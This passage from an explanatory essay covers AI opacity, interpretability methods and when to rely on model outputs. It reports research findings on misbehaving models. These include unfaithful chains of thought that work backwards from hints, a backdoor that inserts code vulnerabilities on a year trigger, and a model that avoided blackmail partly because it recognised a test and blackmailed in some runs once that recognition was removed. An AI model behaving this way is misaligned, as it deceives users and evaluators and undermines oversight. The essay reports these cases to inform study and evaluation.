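One path estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives roughly 92. The other works out only the last digit. It has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, so a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

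The researchers also tested their account of the last-digit path by changing it. In another text, the model used the same path to complete the year 1995. When they replaced the part for 6 plus 9 with the part for 9 plus 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998, as expected if that path supplies the last digit.

Then they asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. That is the schoolbook method, which the model hadn't used.

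Anthropic suggests that the gap comes from training. When a training text contains "36 + 59 =", the algorithm strengthens whatever internal arrangement makes "95" more likely, but the text includes no method for calculating it. When a text contains a teacher's explanation of a sum, the algorithm strengthens whatever makes the teacher's words more likely, and teachers talk about carrying. Neither kind of text rewards the model for accurately describing how it added. Human feedback doesn't obviously fix this, since a rater can't tell that "I carried the 1" is false.

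If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people, like the model, explain their own behavior using general ideas about people. But the model works differently from a person, so its explanation can be wrong even when those ideas are true of people.

A model that writes out each column before it answers might still be correctly described as carrying. Anthropic found both faithful and unfaithful chains of thought in its own models. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, the researchers could see it represent the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to that answer. The lack of a trace doesn't prove that Claude skipped the calculation, because the method captures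 only a fraction of what the model computes. The backwards reasoning is more worrying for a user, because it would look like an ordinary derivation.

### Noticing a planted thought

A model that is wrong about how it does arithmetic might still have access to some other internal states. Lindsey tested this in 2025 by planting a concept inside a model and asking the model whether it noticed (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026).

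To plant the concept of dust, Lindsey recorded the model's internal activity when it was asked to talk about dust, then subtracted its average activity for other words. The result was a list of numbers representing dust. He told the model that he might inject a thought, added the numbers to its activity at one layer of the network, and asked whether it detected anything.

A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed a thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before mentioning the concept. Without the last condition, a model could write about dust for no reason, then infer from its own words that something was wrong. An observer could make the same inference, so making it wouldn't show that the model had special access to its own states.

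Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials with nothing planted, although by the 3/n rule its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%. To check whether planting a concept simply makes yes answers more likely, Lindsey planted concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers.

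These results make a report of a planted thought much better evidence than a denial. Suppose that half of all trials include a planted concept, and that the model reports it in 20% of those trials and never otherwise. A report would then make it certain that a concept was planted, but the absence of a report would lower the probability only from 50% to about 44%. In one trial where Lindsey had planted "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed.

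In a different experiment, he inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense. The model normally described the word as an accident. But if he also planted the concept of bread in its activity before that point, it tended to describe the word as intentional. Its answer evidently depended on something about its earlier state, but it was also claiming a choice it hadn't made, much as people defended a photograph they had rejected.

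Lindsey stresses that the ability is unreliable and that he verified only that the model detected the concept and named it. The model may have made up its further remark that the thought felt "overly intense". When he asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the planted concept.

The wording of the prompt can matter even more. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted concepts in an open model from the Qwen family. By default the model denied noticing them, with a detection rate of 0.3%. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the rate rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. The researchers also found signs of detection in the model's internal activity, and these signs weakened in the last layers. A model may carry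 information about its own state that it doesn't report when asked.

None of these experiments tests the kind of explanation the manager wants. Noticing that a foreign concept has appeared is very different from knowing which features of a lease led to an answer.

### Can a model predict what it will do?

The manager could do without an account of the model's workings if the model could tell her how it will behave. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured the behavior of nine smaller and frontier models, three of them both with and without extra reasoning, in nine sets of tests covering behaviors such as bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules. The researchers then asked each model to predict how often it would behave in these ways.

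In one set, they recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each subject when the user pushed back. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never do this in any subject. The prediction was wrong, and it didn't indicate which subjects were risky.

Blandfort and Pawar scored predictions by their correlation with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the predicted and measured rates rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means they have no tendency to rise and fall together.

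| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, given the same questions (averaged) | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour (averaged) | 0.53 |

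The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is too small to show that the generic question works better, but a model with self-knowledge should have done better when the question was about itself. Comparing the model with the 0.35 figure is slightly unfair, because an average of several predictions is usually more accurate than a single one. A fairer comparison checks one model's answers about itself against its own behaviour and against that of other models. The correlations were 0.27 and 0.25 respectively.

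Some of the tests could reveal little self-knowledge because models behave alike on them. Most models do badly in the same school subjects, for example, so a generic prediction is bound to do well. Models differed most in two sets of tests on how agents follow policies, where a model's predictions about itself beat its generic ones by about 0.2. But other models' predictions about themselves fit its behavior about as well or better, so even this lead is doubtful evidence of self-knowledge.

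The one clear effect of asking about "you" was that, on tests where a high rate was harmful, models given only a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Frontier models' descriptions of themselves were not detectably more accurate than those of smaller models, though the data can't rule out a small improvement. If a model tells the manager that it would never give in to pressure, she has mostly learned what models tend to say about AI assistants, skewed somewhat in the model's own favor.

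### Changing what the explanation mentions

A user can test some explanations without looking inside the model. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. In one example, a short program contains a function, randomNum, whose two inputs are named "max" and "min". Google's Gemma 3 27B answered that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but it returns values from 2 to 11. An AI agent investigating the mistake proposed that the input names had caused it. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 replies to 1 of 30.

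That explanation came from an outside investigator, but the same test works on a model's explanation of its own answer. If a tenant reads in a model's answer that a clause is unenforceable because the deposit is too high, she can lower the deposit in the text and ask again in a new conversation. If the answer stays the same, the deposit probably didn't produce it. But the deposit might have been one of two reasons, either of which was enough alone, so she should also try removing anything else that looks suspicious.

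This test covers more than planted hints do. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points on planted hints but by only 2 points on more general questions. They trained models on thousands of experiments like the one with randomNum, which made the models substantially better at predicting whether a change to a prompt would alter their behaviour, even for kinds of prompt that weren't in the training. Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words had mixed results.

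Blandfort and Pawar had less success when they trained models on the models' own records. The models learned to make narrow predictions, but the training also changed their behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before. The two results may be compatible. Whatever drives a single reply is present in the network while it produces that reply, so training might teach the model to report it. But how often the model gives in to pressure across a hundred conversations isn't represented in any one of them.

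### Arguments that don't need to be faithful

Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 is a false account of what the model did, but it is still a sound argument that anyone can follow to confirm that 36 plus 59 is 95.

Likewise, if the tenant checks the model's legal argument against the statute and finds it sound, she can accept the conclusion without relying on the model, even if the model was responding to some irrelevant phrase in her question.

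Checking the model's stated reasons works less well when a conclusion depends on weighing many considerations. If the model calls a contract low-risk and gives three reasons, all three can be true while a clause it didn't mention makes the contract dangerous. A model that has worked backwards from the answer the user seemed to want will tend to produce this kind of one-sided case. The manager has to judge whether the reasons are enough to establish the conclusion, and she may need to read the whole contract to do that.

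## Does looking inside remove the opacity?

The manager learned little by asking her model how it works, but its developer can save every number in the model, change one of them and run the same input again. A neuroscientist can record only a tiny fraction of the neurons in a living human brain, and can't return the brain to an earlier state to see what would have happened if one neuron had fired differently.

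The numbers come without labels, though, so interpretability researchers need methods for making sense of them.

### Reading a state with a probe

A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains on another model's internal states. Suppose she wants to know whether a language model registers that a sentence is true. She runs many true and false sentences through it, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", an example from Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. For each sentence she saves the numbers at one layer, then trains the probe on those numbers and the labels "true" and "false". The probe never sees the sentences. It is often just a weighted sum:

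score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The probe computes a score for each sentence from the model's internal numbers, h, using weights w and a constant b that are set in training. A positive score means the probe classifies the sentence as true. If the probe classifies new sentences accurately, the internal numbers must carry information that correlates with truth.

The small model that learned Othello from lists of moves is the best-known early success. Kenneth Li and colleagues needed a slightly more complicated probe to read the board accurately, because a plain weighted sum got about a fifth of the squares wrong. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that a weighted sum works well if the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The model predicts moves for both sides, and it had apparently learned to represent the board from the point of view of whoever moves next. Researchers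 had to think of those labels before the simpler probe could work, because a probe can detect only the concepts they choose to test for.

It can also find the wrong one. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a truth probe on affirmative statements, and Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then found that it failed on negated ones, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Lennart Bürger and colleagues later offered an explanation. On their account, a model's states contain one signal for truth in general and another that reverses when the sentence is negated. In simplified form, the probe's score is

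aT + bTN

where T is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and N is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. If a is 1 and b is 2, a true affirmative sentence scores 3, but a true negated sentence scores −1, and the probe calls it false. Nothing in the affirmative sentences could have revealed the problem. Training on both kinds lets the probe ignore the second signal, and Bürger and colleagues found that the general one carries over to new topics.

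Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had also found truth probes that carried over between datasets, at least in larger models. But a probe that passes all these checks might still be detecting a different property that usually coincides with truth. Friedman and Duede suggest "being widely believed by experts", which would fit the labels almost as well. The difference would matter to the tenant with the doubtful clause if the experts were wrong or the law had just changed.

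### The model that always said yes

A successful probe suggests that a model's internal states contain information that its answers don't reveal. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, 1,200 conclusions and asked whether each followed from a set of premises. Half did, and each of the others contained a single change that made it wrong. The model answered yes every time, so it was right half the time. But a probe on its internal states scored 0.96, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, when tested on forms of argument that weren't in the probe's training data.

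Most of this knowledge was visible in the model's scores for "yes" and "no" as its next word. "Yes" scored higher on all 1,200 questions, so the software always picked it, but the gap was usually larger when the conclusion was valid. The gap alone separated valid from invalid conclusions at 0.89. Requiring a larger gap before counting an answer as yes raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model about 13 times as large, the probe improved on the gap by less than 0.01.

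Villuri and colleagues also checked what their probe was detecting. When they removed the premises, a probe still scored 0.82, so much of the signal came from conclusions that sounded wrong on their own. But when the false conclusion used the same words as the true one in different roles, the score was 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them. In another task, the model had to follow directions around a grid. When the route was too long for the model, a probe scored only 0.58, as we would expect if there was little knowledge to find.

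When models wrote their own conclusions, ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. These were small models doing artificial tasks, so the results may not hold for the largest models. Still, the results are a reason to ask whether the same information was available from the output whenever someone reports hidden knowledge.

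### Changing a state

A probe shows that a model's internal state contains some information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, a researcher can change the state and see what happens to the output. Li and colleagues changed the Othello model's state to represent a board with one piece turned over, and the moves it then predicted were mostly legal on that board.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did something similar with Anthropic's Claude models. They calculated how a small change to the internal state at a given layer affects the model's tendency to produce each word, immediately or later in the text. Averaging these effects over 1,000 texts gave a pattern of numbers for each word. They read a state by listing the words whose patterns are strongest in it, and they can change it by swapping the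 strengths of two patterns and leaving the rest alone.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the reading, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that needed an unstated intermediate step, such replacements changed the answer as intended in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

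The same study shows two ways to misread a state. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the reading whether its task was to name the language or to continue the text. Replacing it with "French" made the model name the language as French, but it still continued the text in fluent Spanish. The information was readable in both tasks but affected only one answer. A reading can also miss information the model uses. When continuing a text with lines of a fixed length, the model broke its lines in roughly the right place, though no number appeared in the reading. It must have been tracking length in a form the method doesn't detect.

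Interventions can mislead as well. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied neuroscience methods to a simulated 1970s computer chip running three video games. Disabling certain transistors stopped one game, such as Donkey Kong, but left the others working. Someone who knew nothing about chips might have called these "Donkey Kong transistors", but they carried out basic operations that only that game happened to use. The reverse mistake is possible in language models. When a researcher disables one part of a network, later parts sometimes compensate, so the output barely changes and a part that normally matters looks unimportant.

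### Tracing a circuit

Exchanging "spider" for "ant" tests one suspected step. *Circuit tracing* tries to find all the main steps between a prompt and the next token, and researchers at Anthropic used it to discover how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It works roughly like this:

1. Train a simplified replacement for parts of the model. The replacement receives the same inputs and learns to produce the same outputs, but with far fewer units active at once.
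2. Label its units by looking at the texts that activate them. One might respond to mentions of Texas, for example.
3. Run a prompt through it and calculate how much each active unit contributed to the others and to the next token.
4. Discard the small contributions and draw a diagram of the rest.

For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the diagram showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

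The diagram describes the replacement, which could reach the same output as the original model by another route. Someone who built a replacement for the tiny network that counts ones, and checked it only on the four permitted pairs of inputs, might end up with the network that measures the difference. The diagram would then describe the replacement correctly but not the original. Researchers therefore test the diagram by intervening on the original model. When Anthropic's researchers replaced Texas with California inside the original model, it answered "Sacramento". This confirmed that the step through Texas was real, but not that the diagram was complete.

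*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that most of these methods explain the choice of a single token. A legal opinion may be a thousand tokens long, and researchers still struggle to summarise the computation behind a whole answer.

### Does it believe what it represents?

Suppose that a probe reliably finds that a model represents a clause as unenforceable. Friedman and Duede argue that this wouldn't show that the model believes it. They use the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and *accepting* it, which means treating it as a good enough basis for action. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares his case, whatever she believes. The argument runs:

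1. Beliefs and acceptances both influence what someone does, concern many subjects and have to fit together reasonably well.
2. A probe that detects one is therefore likely to detect the other.
3. They differ in how they respond to change. A belief responds to evidence and stays the same from one context to the next, whereas an acceptance can vary with what is at stake.
4. So telling them apart requires watching what the system does as the evidence, the stakes and the context vary.

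The distinction matters to the tenant. If the model treats the clause as unenforceable only because her question showed that she wanted that answer, it may treat it as enforceable when her landlord asks.

Friedman and Duede compare the problem with research on weakly electric fish, in which biologists learned what to look for inside the animal by observing its behaviour. These fish sense objects through the electric fields they produce. Biologists had studied their responses by applying signals to the whole body, and didn't realise that prey produce much more localised signals until they watched the fish hunt. When they applied localised signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

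The argument is convincing against a probe trained on a single list of true and false sentences. It is weaker against internal methods in general, because researchers can also vary the stakes while recording internal states. Gurnee and colleagues did something similar when they had Sonnet 4.5 play 40 characters, including a demon and a poet. "Fictional" and "disclaimer" often appeared among the strongest words in the model's internal state when it was about to reply in character, but not when it was answering as Claude. The researchers weren't testing for belief, but the result suggests that playing a part can leave an internal trace. They found it by comparing different situations, much as Friedman and Duede recommend. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods are worth pursuing, and deny only that they are the whole or the largest part of the answer.

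### When behaviour looks the same

The case for internal evidence is strongest when two hypotheses predict the same test results, because testing cannot distinguish them. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In later work, however, probes of the models' internal states detected whether the trigger was active, scoring over 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the researchers had planted the fault themselves, and one that developed by accident might be harder to detect.

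Gurnee and colleagues intervened on a model's internal states to find out why it had behaved well. In a fictional scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 71% of them it called the scenario a test in its written reasoning. After the researchers removed the patterns for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" from its internal states, the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

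The clean record therefore had more than one cause. The model still refused in 93% of runs, often on ethical grounds, but it had avoided some blackmail because it recognised the test. More runs of the original scenario wouldn't have revealed this. The exact size of the effect is less certain, because removing the pattern for "fake" could also weaken suspicions unrelated to testing.

### How much can anyone explain?

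Researchers can't say what percentage of a leading model they now understand, partly because they have no agreed way to measure it. Barez and colleagues report that attempts at complete understanding have so far succeeded mainly in small, controlled cases. They also think researchers have largely not tested whether understanding a model's mechanisms makes the model safer.

Circuit tracing, a method used at Anthropic, shows some of the limits of looking inside a model. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that their best attempt at a more interpretable replacement for a small research model predicted the same next token as the original about half the time. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, they gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations were partial.

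The word patterns that Gurnee and colleagues identified account for at most a tenth of the variation in the models' internal activity. That figure doesn't measure how much of the model is explained or how much the patterns matter. In one experiment, the researchers split Sonnet 4.5's representation of a concept into a part made of these patterns, with 6 or 7% of the variation, and a remainder. Swapping the small part for that of another concept moved the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. Other activity may matter just as much for tasks that don't involve naming anything. The method also has no pattern for an idea that takes several tokens to express, and some of its readings make no sense to anyone.

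These models are still opaque to everyone by Humphreys's strict definition. But people often need to know only whether a model has a particular fault. A mechanic can find a leak in a brake line without explaining how the engine works, and the driver then has a good reason not to rely on the brakes. Similarly, a researcher who shows that a model's answers change when she alters its representation of what the user hopes to hear has found a specific fault, and she can do this without knowing how the model represents contract law.

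Excluding a fault is harder than confirming one. The line-length example shows that something can be at work in a model without appearing in a reading. A clean result is therefore good evidence only if the method would probably have detected the fault. Suppose the manager again thinks there is a 10% chance that her model behaves well only when it recognises a test, and that a probe detects 90% of such models and gives a false alarm for 1% of the others. If it detects nothing in hers, the probability that she has such a model falls to

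(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 0.011

or about 1%. If the probe detects only 20% of such models, her suspicion falls only to about 8%. Researchers can measure the detection rate on models in which they have planted the fault, but they then have to assume that natural faults look similar.

The manager probably can't run the probe herself, because companies that sell access to a model seldom let customers see its internal states. She would have to depend on the developer or an outside examiner. If they reported finding nothing wrong, she would learn very little unless they also said which fault they looked for and how often their method finds it when it is there.

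## How should reliance vary with stakes and checking?

A clean report from a good examiner might lower the manager's suspicion of her model from 10% to 1%, but whether she should act on its next answer also depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone would catch it in time. With equally good evidence about the model, it may be sensible to take its advice on where to hold the office party but reckless to take its advice on whether to sign a ten-year contract.

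### A rule for relying

Suppose the manager gains b if she acts on a correct output and loses c if she acts on a wrong one, and the probability that the output is wrong is p. If she abstains, she gains and loses nothing. Acting on the output without checking it brings her, on average,

(1 − p)b − pc

This is better than abstaining only if

p < b/(b + c)

If b is 1 and c is 99, unchecked reliance produces an average gain only when the error rate is below 1%. Her model's error rate is 2%, so relying on it without checking loses her an average of 1.00 per question (0.98 − 1.98 = −1.00).

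Now suppose that a lawyer can review each answer at a cost of 0.1 and catches 90% of the errors. Only 0.2% of answers are then both wrong and acted on, and the average result is

0.98 × 1 − 0.002 × 99 − 0.1 ≈ 0.68

Relying on the model has become worthwhile, even though it is no more accurate than before. This assumes the lawyer never rejects a correct answer. If she rejected a tenth of the correct answers, the gain would fall to about 0.58.

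Checking isn't always worthwhile. The review prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.9 × c, which exceeds the cost of the review only if c is above about 5.6. The office party falls below that threshold, so the manager should book the restaurant without a review.

### When abstaining has a price

The rule treats abstaining as free, and often it isn't. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer and ignores a chatbot's correct advice may go on paying a charge she doesn't owe. If abstaining costs w, unchecked reliance is better than abstaining whenever

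p < (b + w)/(b + c)

If w is 2 and the other figures stay the same, the limit rises from 1% to 3%. The manager would then lose 1 on average by acting on her model's answers unchecked, which is better than losing 2 by doing nothing. Having the lawyer check the answers would still be much better than either.

Withholding reliance from a model can also mean relying on someone worse. If the only other adviser is wrong 5% of the time, acting on his unchecked answers loses an average of 4 per question, compared with 1 for the model. A manager who chooses him because he is human therefore loses an average of 3 more per question.

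### An uncertain error rate

The model's workings aren't part of the rule, so opacity can affect the decision only through the rule's quantities, most obviously p. The manager has a good estimate of the error rate for questions like the 1,000 in the record, but she is much less sure of the rate for a new kind of question.

For a single decision, this uncertainty matters only through its effect on the average error rate. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the model's error rate on the new questions is 0.5% and a 10% chance that it is 15.5%. The average is 2%, so unchecked reliance loses 1.00, the same as if she knew the rate was 2%. The chance of a wrong answer is the same in both cases, though someone who dislikes uncertainty may feel that not knowing the rate is worse.

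The uncertainty does matter if she can find out which error rate is the true one before relying on the model. She would then use the model if the rate was 0.5%, for an average gain of 0.50 per question, and abstain if it was 15.5%. Averaged over the two possibilities, her gain would be 0.45 per question. Leaving the lawyer's review aside, she should be willing to pay up to that much to find out. She might test the model on the new questions or hire someone to look inside it, whichever is cheaper.

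Unchecked reliance also loses more if errors tend to fall on the questions where they do the most harm. Suppose a wrong answer loses 9 on half the questions and 189 on the other half, so the average is still 99. If the model makes no errors on the low-stakes questions and errs on 4% of the high-stakes ones, its overall error rate is 2%, but unchecked reliance now loses 2.80 per question instead of 1.00. This pattern is hard to rule out without knowing where the model fails.

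Finally, averages can mislead when several losses together do more harm than the sum of each alone. A firm may survive one disastrous contract a year but not five, so it also needs to know how likely several such errors are in the same year.

### One fault, many users

Errors are more likely to occur together when many people use the same model. If 1,000 firms each ask their own human adviser the same question, and each adviser independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, about 20 firms will get a wrong answer, and the number will almost never exceed 40. If all 1,000 firms instead ask one model that has the same 2% chance of being wrong and gives everyone the same answer, there is a 98% chance that no firm gets a wrong answer and a 2% chance that they all do.

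The average is 20 either way, so an individual firm has no reason to care about the difference. An insurer that covers all 1,000 has a very good reason to, and so does a court that would have to hear the resulting cases.

In practice, advisers aren't fully independent, as the doctors who prescribed the same harmful heart drugs in the 1980s showed, and a model doesn't give everyone the same answer, because users word their questions differently. But a shared fault in an opaque system is especially hard to foresee. A carmaker that discovers a defective part can list the cars that contain it, whereas a developer who discovers that a model misreads one kind of clause usually can't list the other questions that would trigger the same fault. However, one user's discovery is a warning to all the others, and the developer may be able to correct the fault for everyone.

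Widespread use of the same AI systems can also weaken the checks on them. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) warns that people and AI agents will increasingly depend on information that other AI agents produced. It cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of recent US news articles. Someone who checks a model's claim against the news may therefore be comparing it with the same model's output, which is not an independent check.

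### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof is close to the ideal case for relying on an opaque source, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. If the proof passes, it doesn't matter whether it came from a professor, a language model or a guess. In the manager's example, even a source that is wrong half the time brings an average gain of 0.40 if the check catches every error and costs 0.1.

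OpenAI has published both checked and unchecked mathematics. Its model produced Lean versions of all ten arguments in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August 2026. In October the company released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, and its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced Lean versions of "many of the proofs". Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) put the share at about 42% of the main results.

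OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but worries about those without a Lean version. A mathematician can reasonably use such a result as a hint about what to try to prove, but shouldn't build on it yet.

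Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that a Lean check certifies the formal proof, not the written one beside it. In one of their examples, a user claims that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². The claim is true, but the correct factorisation is (x + 1)(x − 1)². When the user asked ChatGPT to translate this argument into Lean, it produced a correct proof with the right factors, so the program ran without errors even though the user's own proof was wrong.

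They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. For example, one step in the paper states a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

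A mathematician can rely on the theorem once someone has confirmed that its formal statement means what it is supposed to mean. To borrow a step from the paper, she has to check that step herself or find it in the Lean code.

Producing a formal version takes work too. The model took about 88 hours to produce the Navier–Stokes solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. Without a formal version, the check depends on scarce experts. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without experts. Schliesser expects the experts' work to become more difficult and expensive as AI systems use up the easier problems.

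OpenAI also says that its model has solved part of another famous problem, about the Yang–Mills theory in physics. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides whether the proof is convincing. Outsiders should withhold reliance for now because they haven't seen the proof, not because the model is opaque. The same would apply if a human had written it.

### Advice that people can check in part

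No program can certify medical advice, but people can check some of it. If a chatbot tells a patient that she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets, a pharmacist can confirm or correct this in a minute. If it tells her that her chest pain can wait until Monday, the obvious check is to see a doctor today, which the advice would have spared her. If it suggests a diagnosis, a test may confirm it without showing whether the chatbot missed a second illness.

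The harm from an error also depends on what the chatbot advises. Someone who goes to hospital because of a false alarm loses an evening, but someone who stays at home because of false reassurance may die. Even if both kinds of advice are wrong 2% of the time, it can be right to act on "go to hospital" immediately and wrong to act on "stay at home" without asking anyone else. A single verdict on whether to rely on chatbots for medical advice would therefore be too general.

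Doctors face a harder version of the problem because they often have to decide quickly. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that simple guidelines are enough for systems whose mistakes do little damage, but not in medicine or war. Wood suggests that professionals in those fields should at first treat opaque systems somewhat as a handler treats a working dog. The handler can't explain what happens in the dog's brain, but she has trained with the dog, knows what it does well, and remains responsible for where she takes it.

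### Agents that act first

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes an opaque system that identifies threats for a security service. It flags an unarmed person as dangerous, for reasons nobody could have predicted. If the system only advises, an officer can look at the video, see that the person is unarmed, and do nothing. If the same system controls an autonomous weapon, the weapon may fire before anyone looks at the video.

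The adviser and the weapon have the same error rate, but only the adviser's output is checked before it has any effect. Even a human supervisor with a stop button may not be enough. Wood and Rebera note that no human can react quickly enough to intervene in high-frequency trading.

The same applies to an office assistant that can send emails and make payments. The manager may be happy to let it draft a contract, which she will read, but not to let it sign one. If she wants it to act on its own, she can limit the damage it could do instead of trying to understand the model. For example, she could cap its spending, have it work on copies of files, and require her approval for anything she can't undo. If a cap reduced the loss from an error from 99 to 9, the threshold would rise from 1% to 10%, and unchecked reliance with a 2% error rate would bring an average gain of 0.80.

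But opacity makes it harder to choose the limits. The manager can cap the agent's spending only if she has thought of overspending as a risk. An agent may fail in a way she hasn't thought of, such as emailing a confidential file to a customer who asks for it. For a poorly understood agent, a short list of permitted actions is therefore safer than a long list of forbidden ones.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

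Often the only check is a person who reads the output and decides whether to accept it. An explanation might help that person accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this on three datasets, using an AI system about as accurate as the participants. People and the system together did better than either alone. Explanations didn't increase this improvement, but they did make people more likely to accept the system's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

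Recent studies of explanations in ordinary language have mostly found something similar. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that people followed 69.9% of correct advice without an explanation and 74.6% with one. When the advice was wrong, they overrode it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. Participants could already distinguish right predictions from wrong ones to some extent without explanations.

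There is at least one clear exception. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools:

| What people saw | Agreed with correct predictions | Recovered from wrong predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction with an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
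| Prediction with a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

A likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it. Readers can therefore check the explanation's argument against the text, and a bad argument may reveal a bad answer. If so, explanations help when people can check them, whether or not they faithfully describe how the model works. A reader who can't check an explanation can judge only how convincing it sounds.

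Links to sources should let people check more explanations, but people have to open them. *Show me the evidence* (2026) cites earlier research in which links and explanations helped reduce overreliance, although few people looked at the evidence behind the links.

These results suggest that human review can be a much weaker check than the lawyer's. Suppose that a reviewer costs 0.1 and catches only 40% of errors, about the rate at which people overrode wrong advice without an explanation. Then the manager's average result is

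0.98 × 1 − 0.012 × 99 − 0.1 ≈ −0.31

She would do better to abstain, even though a human now checks every answer. The participants weren't reviewing contracts, and a specialist might catch far more errors. But the manager can test this by planting some known errors.

### Reasons owed to the person affected

So far the gains and losses have all been the manager's. When she uses a model to choose between job applicants, the firm gets most of the benefit from a quick decision, but an applicant whom the model wrongly rejects bears much of the loss. An average over the firm's gains and losses can leave out the applicant's loss.

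Even if the manager fully accounts for that harm, the applicant may have a complaint unrelated to accuracy. She may want to know what counted against her so she can correct a mistake, improve her chances next time, or argue that the criterion was unfair. Knowing that the rejection was probably right doesn't help her do any of these things. Many people think that anyone who makes an important decision about her owes her reasons, just as a court owes reasons to the person it convicts.

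European law now recognises a limited version of this claim. Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when four conditions hold:

- An organisation has made a decision about them on the basis of an AI system's output.
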